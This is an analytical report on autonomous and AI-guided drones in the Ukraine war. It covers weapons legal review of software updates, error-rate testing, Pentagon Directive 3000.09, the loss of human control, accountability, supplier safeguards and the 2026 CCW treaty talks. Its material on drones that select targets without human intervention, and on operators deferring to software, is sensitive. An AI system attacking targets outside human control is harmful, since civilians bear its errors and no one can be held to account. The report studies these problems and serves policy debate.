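Meduza concluded in October 2025 that Ukraine wasn't winning despite its drones, and that Russia's larger army, air superiority and artillery mattered more. That conclusion quickly became dated. By June 2026, a small but growing number of European officials and analysts thought Ukraine might be on a path to victory, according to Defense One's *Thanks largely to robots, Ukraine is now talking about winning* (2026). Their view could become outdated just as quickly.

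### Disagreements about facts and about words

Much of the disagreement is over what counts as a "revolution". Mandle expects a revolutionary weapon to affect strategic outcomes and make conventional armies obsolete or reshape them. Zagorodnyuk says no earlier revolution made all other weapons redundant and this one won't either. Fried (2025), in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, avoids the problem by describing a tactical revolution whose strategic impact is still in question, which seems a fair description of the war up to 2025.

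Other disagreements are about facts. Bronk and Zagorodnyuk make different predictions about a war between Russia and NATO, and no war has tested them. Analysts also disagree about how much drones contributed to Russia's failure in 2026. Comparing sectors of the front could help, because Russia still had more drones than Ukraine in some places where it concentrated its attacks. If it advanced no faster there than elsewhere, after allowing for the number of troops and the strength of the defences, drone numbers probably mattered less than Ukraine's planning or Russia's shortage of men. Both armies probably have the records needed for this comparison, but neither has published them.

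## Can testing, legal review and human control keep up?

The laws of war are the same for a weapon that engineers revise every week as for one they revise every ten years. Whoever plans or carries out an attack has three main duties. Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects. Proportionality rules out an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions include doing everything feasible to check the target and calling off the attack if it turns out to be civilian.

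A fourth duty arises before anyone uses the weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state runs its own review and doesn't have to publish the result. Ukraine, Russia and China have joined the protocol. The United States has not, but its policy requires legal reviews.

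A weapons review covers a weapon's normal, expected use, so approval doesn't make every attack with that weapon lawful. With a remote-controlled drone, the reviewer can assume that the pilot will tell a tank from a tractor. If software chooses the target, the reviewer has to find out how often it confuses the two, and a software update may change that error rate.

### Which update needs a new review?

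Article 36 does not specify how much a weapon must change before it counts as new. One of the most detailed public answers is in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, or the enemy's likely countermeasures, "substantially differ" from before, so that the earlier approval no longer covers it. After smaller changes, testers only have to check that critical safety features still work.

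Suppose an army has approved a drone that searches a set area of farmland and attacks any tank it finds. The developer tested it between May and September and retrains the recognition software every three weeks. That autumn the developer proposes four updates:

| Update | Main risk | New senior approval under the directive? |
|---|---|---|
| More pictures of the same tanks on farmland | The software gets worse at something it used to do well | Probably not |
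| Pictures of tanks in snow | Civilian vehicles look different in snow too | Yes, if the first approval covered only snow-free ground |
| Trucks added to the target list | Civilians also drive trucks | Almost certainly |
| Minimum score for an attack lowered from 0.85 to 0.70 | The drone finds more tanks under nets but attacks more tractors | Unclear |

The last update is the most difficult for legal review. An engineer changes one number, without retraining the software or adding a new type of target, so a lawyer reading a list of changes might easily overlook it. But suppose the change raises the share of civilian vehicles that the software labels as tanks from 1% to 4%. If the drone passes 50 civilian vehicles and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false label rises from about 40% to 87%. A measured rise in errors would therefore be a better reason for a new review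 than the type of code changed.

Measuring a low error rate takes many pictures. If the software makes no mistakes on *n* civilian vehicles, testers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below roughly 3 ÷ *n*. They need 300 faultless results to show that the rate is under 1%, and 3,000 to show that it is under 0.1%. Ten frames of the same tractor provide little more evidence than one. Each test should also use new pictures, because developers who know the test can train for it. Testing 17 updates a year in just one kind of weather would therefore take 51,000 pictures, at 3,000 per update.

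Ukraine's defence ministry is unusually well placed to do this because it has drone video and hidden test pictures. In the United States, the military services run the tests, while the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation sets the standards and oversees the largest programmes. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

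Timing is the other difficulty. If a review takes two months, the developer in this example will have replaced the software twice before it ends. Reviewers could approve a range of changes in advance. They would specify the target list, the terrain, the highest acceptable error rate and the test, and the developer could then release any update that passed. US regulators already allow something similar for AI in medical devices. This approach would work less well for weapons, because an enemy can make the test images outdated by repainting its tanks.

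Slowing down every update would also be risky, because a faulty version would stay in use longer. The directive treats fast revision partly as a safety feature. Before troops get an autonomous weapon, tests must show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

### The American approval process

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. At the first stage they check that the design leaves room for human judgment, that the weapon will stop or consult its operator if it can't keep to the intended time and area, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. At the second stage they look at test results, training and the full legal review.

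Many weapons are exempt from this process, though not from ordinary testing and legal review. An FPV drone with terminal guidance is exempt because a person picks the target. A supervised autonomous gun that defends a base against incoming drones is also exempt. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review for urgent military need. The Pentagon must now tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days, explaining the reason and how long it should last, under a provision reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

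The public learns much less. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through review. Outsiders therefore can't tell how long a review takes or whether any weapon has failed one.

The overdue update to the directive could change these rules. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline for the update, which the Pentagon seems to have missed, and also orders a yearly review. CSIS notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. A yearly review may be frequent enough for a document that sets procedures, even if developers change the code every few days. It is unclear when the update will appear. A Pentagon memo of 30 November set dates for creating the Autonomous Warfare Command,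 but the milestones listed in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) do not include the directive.

The White House memorandum calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for reliable, controllable AI and for standard test methods within 120 days. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days left enough time to analyse the risks of new rules. He worried about friendly fire and about allies withdrawing access to bases after an accident. An enemy might cause such an accident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon.

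In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would make the existing review process a legal requirement. Liang reports that the draft would also require a way to stop each weapon, records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central database of failures and near misses. The database may be the most useful part, because a team that revises its software every few weeks could act on a reported failure almost immediately. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon, and it was uncertain whether the Senate provisions would become law.

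### Ukraine, Russia and China

UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (August 2026) reports that Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stage. It also reports that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons. Both could be true if the ministry has a general rule but no procedure for testing weapons or granting exceptions. In Crimea, Ukraine has tested systems that select their own targets, which suggests that practice is looser than the rule.

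Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone engineer, gave New Scientist more detail about the unconfirmed autonomous attack in 2024. He said troops launched ten quadcopters with no video link, then flew other drones over the area and found that the quadcopters had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. If he is right, people checked the targets only after the attack.

Russia has told UN meetings that people should remain responsible for such weapons but that each state should decide how to control them. It has published nothing comparable to the American approval steps. The Molniya drones that Russian crews launched at Zaporizhzhia had no antennas, so nobody could call them off by radio after launch.

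China backed a ban on lethal autonomous weapons in 2018, but Hepworth and colleagues describe its criteria for defining them as "technologically and logically implausible". One criterion limited the ban to weapons that nobody could stop once they had started, so a manufacturer could apparently avoid it by adding an off switch. The Chinese army does not seem to have published detailed rules for approving autonomous weapons, if it has any.

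### When there are only seconds to decide

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 allows weapons that select their own targets, though a person always decides to activate them. Officials often answer worries about autonomy with the less accurate claim that a person is always involved. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official as saying that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop".

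Even an ordinary FPV drone with terminal guidance can leave a gap between the human decision and the explosion. Suppose the software takes over 500 metres from the target and the drone flies at 90 km/h. If jamming has cut the link, the drone hits 20 seconds after the pilot's decision. In that time a car travelling at 50 km/h covers nearly 280 metres, enough to bring it from well outside the camera's view to right beside the target.

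The directive requires a weapon that can't keep to its intended limits to end the attack or get further instructions from the operator. If jamming cuts it off from the operator, it has to end the attack. Control then depends mainly on what people decided before launch, such as the kind of target, the area and the time allowed. A drone that spends ten minutes looking for tanks in empty fields can still be under fairly close control, but people have very little control over one that searches a city until its fuel runs out, as some Russian drones reportedly do.

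A working link doesn't guarantee control either. If 20 drones each propose a target in the same minute, one supervisor has three seconds to review each. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control because AI leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

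People also tend to trust a machine's answer more than they should, which psychologists call automation bias. In 2003 an American Patriot missile battery near the Iraq-Kuwait border shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as a missile attacking a radar, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop was "a nonsensical argument", because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the software. Everyone is happy when an operator agrees with the software and is right, but an operator who overrules it gains little if right and will presumably be blamed if wrong. His criticism applies much better to a supervisor who confirms a stream of suggestions than to an FPV pilot who finds a tank on the screen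 and marks it before the software locks on.

Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing the idea of human control with "human command", in which a commander gives machines a goal and limits, much as officers do with junior soldiers, without directing each step. This is a better description of how people are likely to use large groups of drones than a pilot at the controls. However, unlike a soldier, current targeting software cannot recognise that an order no longer makes sense or be tried for carrying out a plainly illegal one.

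### Pilots who attack civilians

FPV pilots usually see their targets more clearly than soldiers firing artillery do, and Russian pilots have used that view to attack civilians. The Institute for the Study of War collected reports of 117 FPV strikes on civilian targets between August and December 2025 from statements by Ukrainian officials. Most were on vehicles travelling along roads, including cars, buses and bicycles. Others hit homes, ambulances and clearly marked aid vehicles.

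The institute presents these strikes as an illustrative sample. They are a poor guide to where such attacks are most common, since 47 were in Kharkiv region and only one was in Kherson, despite extensive other evidence of Russian forces hunting civilians with drones there. The sample also depends on Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in publicising Russian crimes.

Some of the strikes may have been mistakes, because both armies use ordinary cars and a pilot's picture often breaks up near the ground. But a pilot could hardly mistake a bicycle for an armoured vehicle. A Russian drone unit called Fobos has also warned on Telegram that "any vehicle" in the area near the front is a "legitimate target". This claim is legally wrong, because a civilian car doesn't become a military target by driving through a dangerous area.

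In October 2025 a UN commission of inquiry reached a similar conclusion after its own investigation, finding that Russia's short-range drone attacks amounted to crimes against humanity and were part of a coordinated policy that had forced thousands of people to flee. The Institute for the Study of War also cites a UN finding that 95% of the civilian harm from drones in January 2025 occurred in Ukrainian-held territory, although the two armies had roughly similar numbers of drones. UN monitors can't work freely in occupied areas and may have missed cases there, but only a very large undercount would explain the difference.

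The pilots in these attacks were watching live video and could have steered away, so the drones had a human in the loop by any ordinary definition. An FPV drone would probably also pass a weapons review, because soldiers can easily use it lawfully. Neither safeguard helps much if pilots want to hit civilians and their commanders allow or encourage it.

A live video link at least gives investigators evidence, such as the footage of attacks on civilians that Russian bloggers have posted. A drone that flies without a link may leave only wreckage, and if its computer burns, investigators may never learn why it selected its target.

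### Would software do better?

An autonomous drone that attacked only tanks would ignore a cyclist if its recognition worked, whereas a human pilot might attack the cyclist to terrorise civilians. But an army that lets its pilots hunt civilians would also decide what its autonomous drones may attack. Russian planners apparently made that decision when they sent a drone to the gas station in Zaporizhzhia.

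Autonomy has a clearer benefit for the soldiers who use it. A crew that can lock on from further away spends less time near the front, and a self-driving ground drone can keep delivering ammunition when its radio fails, so nobody has to risk their life to recover it. Terminal guidance may also protect civilians if fewer drones miss and explode elsewhere. However, more accurate steering helps only if the pilot or the software has chosen the right target, and there is much less evidence that software chooses well.

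Software errors can also spread more widely than human errors usually do, because a bad update gives every drone that carries it the same fault. If an update made 5,000 drones confuse snow-covered tractors with armoured vehicles, and those drones flew without a data link, hundreds could be used up before anyone noticed a pattern.

It may be hard to hold any individual criminally responsible when an autonomous drone hits the wrong target. War-crimes prosecutors generally have to prove that the accused acted with intent or knowledge, though some courts also accept recklessness. A pilot who deliberately flies a drone into a civilian bus meets that standard. But if an approved drone labels the bus as a troop carrier, the commander may have trusted the testers, who trusted the developer's pictures. The state would still be responsible for an unlawful attack, even if no individual was guilty of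 a crime.

Human Rights Watch called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the legal, ethical and accountability problems of autonomous weapons. The Pentagon official quoted by NOTUS said that responsibility for lawful use lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". That principle is reasonable, but a court would still need to establish what those people knew about the software. With frequent updates, it would have to find out which version the drone carried, how that version had performed in tests and who had seen the results.

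### Limits set by suppliers

Companies that sell AI to armies can also try to restrict its use. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang reports that Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions".

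The June White House memorandum tells agencies to make sure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, interprets the memorandum as ending contracts with AI companies that want to limit government use. The text is somewhat narrower, since it applies to companies with a repeated pattern of conduct against the memorandum's policies and allows waivers of up to a year.

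The government has a good argument that a supplier shouldn't be able to switch off a weapon in the middle of a battle, and that elected officials should decide how the country fights. But a supplier may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable, and a model can be too error-prone for a use that is lawful in principle. If suppliers can't refuse, more depends on the Pentagon's own testing. The memorandum also bars companies from materially modifying such a system without the government's knowledge and approval, which is one protection against untested updates.

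Suppliers have much less influence over small drones. An FPV drone's recognition software is usually a small model that a workshop can train, often starting from open-source code that nobody can withdraw. Hardware makers also have little control. DJI suspended business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but more than four years later both armies still fly its Mavics.

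## Why have states not agreed on binding rules for autonomous weapons?

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, and around a hundred states now support or would consider a treaty limiting them. On 21 November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) gave an expert group two more years to write an "instrument", without deciding whether it will be legally binding. Any one of the CCW's 128 parties can block a decision, and Russia kept using that power until the talks ended. The voting rule explains only part of the failure, though, because the majority could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW and has so far chosen not to.

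### Twelve years of talks

The CCW dates from 1980. States add protocols to it, each covering one category of weapon and binding only the states that join it. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, counts five protocols so far. Experts met informally on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the parties then set up a formal expert group that has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven non-binding principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. Many states asked for treaty negotiations at the 2021 review conference but did not get them.

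In 2023 the parties to the CCW told the experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", roughly a list of what a future agreement might contain. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 states that the draft was good enough to start negotiating from. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that more than 70 states took that position a year later. Progress elsewhere in the CCW was slower. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* records that the parties' annual meeting in November 2025 was planned for three days but lasted 31 minutes.

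The experts adopted their elements on 4 September 2026. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives the fullest account of them and of the conference's final document. The elements cover weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention. They exclude weapons for which a person decides the specific target and the time of attack, which would normally include an FPV drone with terminal guidance. Under the elements, states should keep autonomous weapons under a responsible human command, set suitable limits on targets, area and duration, and be able to stop a weapon where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and against operators trusting the machine too much. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objected that the experts had only confirmed general principles of existing law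 and had not agreed on any prohibitions.

### The last night in Geneva

States arrived at the Seventh Review Conference with very different plans for the next stage. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed a middle course (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

| Plan | What the experts would write | Deadline | Days of talks |
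|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A protocol | 2027 | 25 in one year |
| Peru's ambassador | A protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument of undecided legal force | 2028 | 10 a year |

The conference ran into trouble on its first day. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats had expected Russia to object to the custom of letting observers such as the European Union speak. Russia then blocked the agenda. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and had to cancel some formal meetings.

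Most of the bargaining took place behind closed doors, so accounts of it come from diplomats. The most detailed is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* by Løvold (2026), who clearly favours a treaty. He reports that a clear majority backed the Peruvian plan early in the week. By Thursday evening, its main provisions were all in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday afternoon somebody proposed a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. Overnight, the treaty's supporters gave up one point after another. The protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and that presumption was later dropped.

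At about 2 a.m. the text still required the experts to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both phrases, and its head of delegation reportedly said Moscow had not authorised any negotiations. By 3:30 the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

Under the adopted mandate, the experts will work by consensus in 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument that specifies how the laws of war apply to lethal autonomous weapons and how states should implement those laws. They must do so without prejudging the instrument's legal nature. They will also consider whether the law needs to be codified or developed further. Their report, due at the parties' annual meeting in 2028, must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.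 The first session runs from 1 to 5 March 2027.

Reporters described this outcome in almost opposite ways. Bot Mutiny's summary of a Guardian article was headlined *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), while Reuters reported an agreement in The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The two mandates are more informative. In 2023 the parties asked for "a set of elements of an instrument" and in 2026 for "an instrument". The experts have therefore moved from listing the contents of a document to writing it, which is progress, but not much for three years.

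Requiring consensus also gave the treaty's opponents more bargaining power than its supporters. The expert group's mandate was running out, and without a new one the group would have had no task. Russia could wait because that outcome would have suited a state that wanted no rules. The treaty's supporters would have been left with nothing, so they had a reason to accept almost any text. They will be in the same position in 2028 unless they have another forum for negotiations.

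### What the main states and organisations want

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a protocol. They argued that states should settle their remaining differences in negotiations instead of repeating the same discussion. Their supporters also say the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind, according to Jurist, a legal news service.

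The best-known count of states that support binding rules is Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to" a binding instrument, which is a weaker claim because a government open to negotiations may still reject the resulting treaty. Even if a third of the 98 did not actually want binding rules, about half the CCW's parties would.

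The United States prefers a non-binding document. In a working paper of 4 November, it argued that states could apply such a document without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology changes. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. The argument about ratification is sound, but the one about civilians is stronger for accurate steering than for software that chooses targets.

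Russia says that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and that states must balance humanitarian concerns against their defence interests. But if existing law were enough, a protocol restating it would barely constrain Russia. Its refusal to accept even the word "negotiate" suggests that it wants to avoid any process that could lead to new limits. Israel also opposed binding rules. It argued in earlier talks that existing law is sufficient and that autonomy can make attacks more precise. Israeli companies also sell weapons, such as the Harpy, that would be awkward to exempt from binding rules.

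China's position is less clear. It has supported a ban since 2018, but only under its own very narrow definition of autonomous weapons, and it abstained when a UN committee voted in October 2026. It can remain vague while Russia and the United States block binding rules.

Ukraine, Poland and the Baltic states abstained in a similar vote in 2024, and Ukraine was not among the five states that voted against in 2026. It has good reasons both to oppose binding rules and to support them. Drones that need no radio link help a country short of soldiers, but a Russian drone with targeting software has already killed three Ukrainian civilians.

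The ICRC wants two bans, one on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't adequately predict and one on those that target people, and limits on all other autonomous weapons. The first ban had wide support among the experts but was dropped from their final text. In a statement after the conference, ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Three days later, its president told the Security Council that no weapon should put the fighting beyond human control (Spoljaric 2026, *ICRC president*).

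Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result "a significant step forward" in a government statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The chair, Ambassador Julien Thöni, said it showed that diplomacy could still produce results in a divided world. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots replied that delay puts civilians at risk. A diplomat from a country that wants new law gave the fairest assessment, telling Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

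### UN votes and voluntary promises

The UN General Assembly has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. It decides by majority, so no single state can block a resolution, but its resolutions on weapons aren't binding.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| General Assembly, 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| General Assembly, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
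| First Committee, 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The number of votes in favour has hardly changed since 2024, but the United States voted for the first two resolutions and against the next two. Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus joined it in opposing the latest draft, which urges CCW parties to start negotiating an instrument. The 163 states that voted for the draft may not all support a treaty, since an instrument need not be binding. The full Assembly normally votes on its committees' drafts in December.

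In 2023 the UN secretary-general and the ICRC called for a treaty by 2026. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) reports that they renewed the call in August, with that deadline about to pass.

Voluntary declarations have been easier to write but have not clearly gained support. By late 2024, nearly 60 states had endorsed an American declaration on military AI, promising measures such as legal reviews, testing and oversight by senior officials. About 60 also endorsed a "blueprint for action" at a summit in Seoul that year, but China declined. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration. The United States and China did not. The texts differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they don't support the American argument that non-binding rules are the quicker route. None of these declarations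 provides for inspections or penalties.

### The talks beside the weapons

| Year | Talks | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Parties set up the expert group | Islamic State drops grenades from shop-bought quadcopters |
| 2019 | Eleven non-binding principles | The best self-flying racing drone is half as fast as a professional pilot |
| 2021 | No agreement to negotiate | UN experts report on Kargu-2 drones in Libya |
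| 2023 | Mandate to list "elements" | FPV attacks spread in Ukraine; software beats champion drone racers |
| 2024 | Chair's draft text | Terminal guidance and fibre-optic drones at the front |
| 2025 | 42 states ready to negotiate | A Shahed with a camera and an AI module in combat |
| 2026 | Mandate to write an instrument | Ukraine tests drones that select their own targets |

In den Bosch said in a statement on the Government of the Netherlands website that autonomous weapons were "a concern of the future" when the experts began their work, but had become "a topic of today".

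Even if the experts recommend a protocol in 2028, it will take years to enter into force. A CCW protocol does so six months after 20 states have joined it. The protocol on blinding lasers was adopted in October 1995 and entered into force in July 1998. At the same pace, a protocol adopted in November 2028 would enter into force in about August 2031. Drones would go through about nine versions before then if their hardware changed every six months, as on the British timetable.

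A good law doesn't have to change whenever a weapon does, so comparing the pace of negotiations with the pace of weapons development makes the law look worse than it is. The ban on attacking civilians, for example, applied to the first FPV drone without being rewritten. Slow negotiation is a serious problem only if the weapons become harder to limit in the meantime, or if the rules are the kind that go out of date.

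### Does fast change call for early rules?

Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that inaction would leave civilians exposed to "rapidly advancing military technologies". The argument for acting early is that an army gives up a weapon more easily before it has bought thousands, trained crews and come to rely on it. It is probably too late to do this for terminal guidance, which is now an ordinary product. Early rules may still work for weapons that choose their own targets, since both armies in Ukraine seem to use them rarely and with mixed results.

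The United States makes the opposite argument, that binding rules would soon be obsolete. Some rules would be. If states had banned swarms of more than 50 armed drones in 2016, after the American test of the Perdix swarm, then ten years later the ban would have covered nothing known to be in combat. It would not have applied to the drone that crashed in Zaporizhzhia.

Rules based on what a weapon does last much longer. The expert group's draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention, and mentions no particular sensor, chip or kind of AI. That wording fits both the Harpy of the early 1990s and a new drone. The Pentagon has used nearly the same definition since 2012, through every change described in the table, which is good evidence that a definition can survive rapid technical change.

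Technical details such as error rates and test pictures would still need updating, but states can put them in an annex that is easier to amend than the treaty itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention works this way. In 2019, about 20 months after the Salisbury poisoning, its parties added Novichok nerve agents to its lists without negotiating a new treaty.

A rule usually has to be vague to last. In September 2025 delegates were still debating what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). A commander could call almost any search area appropriate. A fixed limit, such as ten minutes and one square kilometre, would be much clearer but might be too strict over open sea and far too loose over a market.

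The ICRC's two proposed bans are more definite but also have gaps. A ban on targeting people would cover the quadcopters that allegedly hunted soldiers near Chasiv Yar in 2024. It might not cover a drone programmed to attack trucks, even though the attack would kill the drivers, or the drone in Zaporizhzhia that investigators think was looking for a propane tank. A ban on unpredictable weapons would need a test for how much unpredictability is too much.

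Rapid change is therefore a weak argument against binding rules, but a good reason to write them about human decisions instead of components and to keep the technical details easy to amend.

### The ban on blinding lasers

Campaigners often cite the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers because states agreed to it before any army had used such weapons widely. The protocol prohibits lasers designed specifically to blind people permanently. A Chinese company was already advertising such a weapon, and the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser until the Pentagon cancelled it, just as states were finishing the protocol. By May 2026 the protocol had 111 parties, including the United States, Russia and China.

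The ban on blinding lasers shows that the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) can prohibit a weapon early, even though it decides by consensus and even when a major power has a prototype. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian reported that the CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons in the past 30 years. That is right if it means limits on the weapons themselves, which were last changed when the landmine rules were revised in May 1996, but the parties added a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003.

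Blinding lasers were easier to give up than autonomous weapons are. Blinding was one narrow use of lasers, so armies could abandon it and still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. Autonomy is useful for nearly everything a drone does, and the same software may help it navigate, follow a target and choose one. Blinding lasers also offered little that a rifle didn't, whereas drones that keep working when jammed have obvious value to an army losing thousands of drones to jamming.

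Permanent blindness is also a recognisable injury that doctors can report, whereas a person killed by an autonomous drone has the same wounds as one killed by a piloted drone.

Perhaps most importantly, the American government dropped its opposition to the laser ban in 1995. On autonomous weapons it has moved the other way, at least in its UN votes. The closest equivalent to the laser ban today would be a ban on autonomous weapons designed to target people, because it would be narrow, respond to the same moral revulsion and leave armies most of what they want from autonomy.

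### Checking for forbidden software

Binding limits on drones that pick their own targets would be hard to verify. Nuclear inspectors can count missiles because missiles are large and take years to build. But an inspector can't identify a drone that picks its own targets by its parts, since a drone with terminal guidance, which steers itself to a target a person has chosen, may have the same parts. The two may differ by only a few lines of code, and a crew could show the inspector lawful software in the morning and load another version that afternoon.

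Random checks would be of limited help. If inspectors examined 300 randomly chosen drones and found no forbidden software, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the drones carried it. Ukraine says it makes 10 million drones a year, so 1% could be 100,000 drones. Russia and Ukraine would also be unlikely to let foreigners read the code that keeps their drones flying, since anyone who obtained it could learn how to defeat the drones.

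Investigators can learn more after an attack if they recover an unencrypted computer, as Ukrainian experts say they did in Zaporizhzhia, but encrypting the next one would be easy. A treaty could require weapons to keep a tamper-proof record of who approved an attack, on what target and with which version of the software. An army could use these records to show that it had obeyed the rules, but it could also hide a violation by claiming that the records had burned.

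States have accepted bans without inspection before, including the blinding-laser protocol and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining the convention, which shows the risk of this approach. But a rule can still be worth having even if weak verification makes full compliance unlikely. Ordering pilots to attack civilians is illegal, for example, even though a commander who does so may escape detection.

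### Rivalry

A more basic objection is that rival armies will not give up a useful weapon whatever the treaty says. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026), a working paper on failures of cooperation, groups arms competition with other problems in which each side acts sensibly and both end up worse off. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the invented scores below, a higher number is better for the army making the choice.

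| This army's choice | Rival holds back | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Deploy | 4 | 1 |

Each army scores one point more by deploying autonomous weapons than by holding back, whatever its rival does. Both therefore deploy and score 1 each, although each would have scored 3 if both had held back.

Rivals who face each other month after month can sometimes do better, because each can threaten to deploy for good if the other cheats. Whether the threat works depends on how soon cheating comes to light. Let *w* be the value an army places on next month compared with this month, from 0 to 1, and let *L* be the number of months before the rival notices. With these scores, holding back is worthwhile only if

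*w*ᴸ ≥ (4 − 3) ÷ (4 − 1) = 1/3

If the rival notices after one month, *w* has to be at least 0.33, which nearly any army would meet. If it takes ten months, *w* has to be at least 0.90. Hidden software therefore makes restraint harder even when both armies would prefer it. Desperation does too, because an army that fears defeat this winter will not care much about next year.

Dasdan uses the war in Ukraine as an example because both sides rapidly expanded their production and use of drones despite international dialogue about weapons. The competition is real, but the example is weaker than it looks. Diplomats in the CCW were discussing autonomous weapons and never asked either army to limit remotely piloted drones. It's also doubtful that both armies would have been better off without drones. Ukraine was short of shells and soldiers, so a mutual ban would probably have helped Russia. If so,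 the table doesn't describe their situation, and Ukraine would have refused a ban even with perfect inspections.

Export controls are a clearer case of rivalry weakening limits on remotely piloted drones. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement from 1987, agreed to be very reluctant to export drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. China, which is not a member, sold armed drones to countries that the United States had turned down. In 2020 the United States loosened its interpretation of the rules, partly so that American companies could compete. FPV drones fall far below those thresholds, and almost anyone can buy the parts, including armed groups that no treaty between states would directly restrain.

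### A treaty without the main producers

Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules must now pursue them outside the CCW, and Reuters reports that some observers and former military officers want governments to be ready to do so. States did this with landmines. After the CCW agreed only modest limits in May 1996, Canada invited willing governments to write their own treaty, and 122 signed a complete ban in December 1997. The 98 states in the campaign's count could start a similar process next year without Russia's consent.

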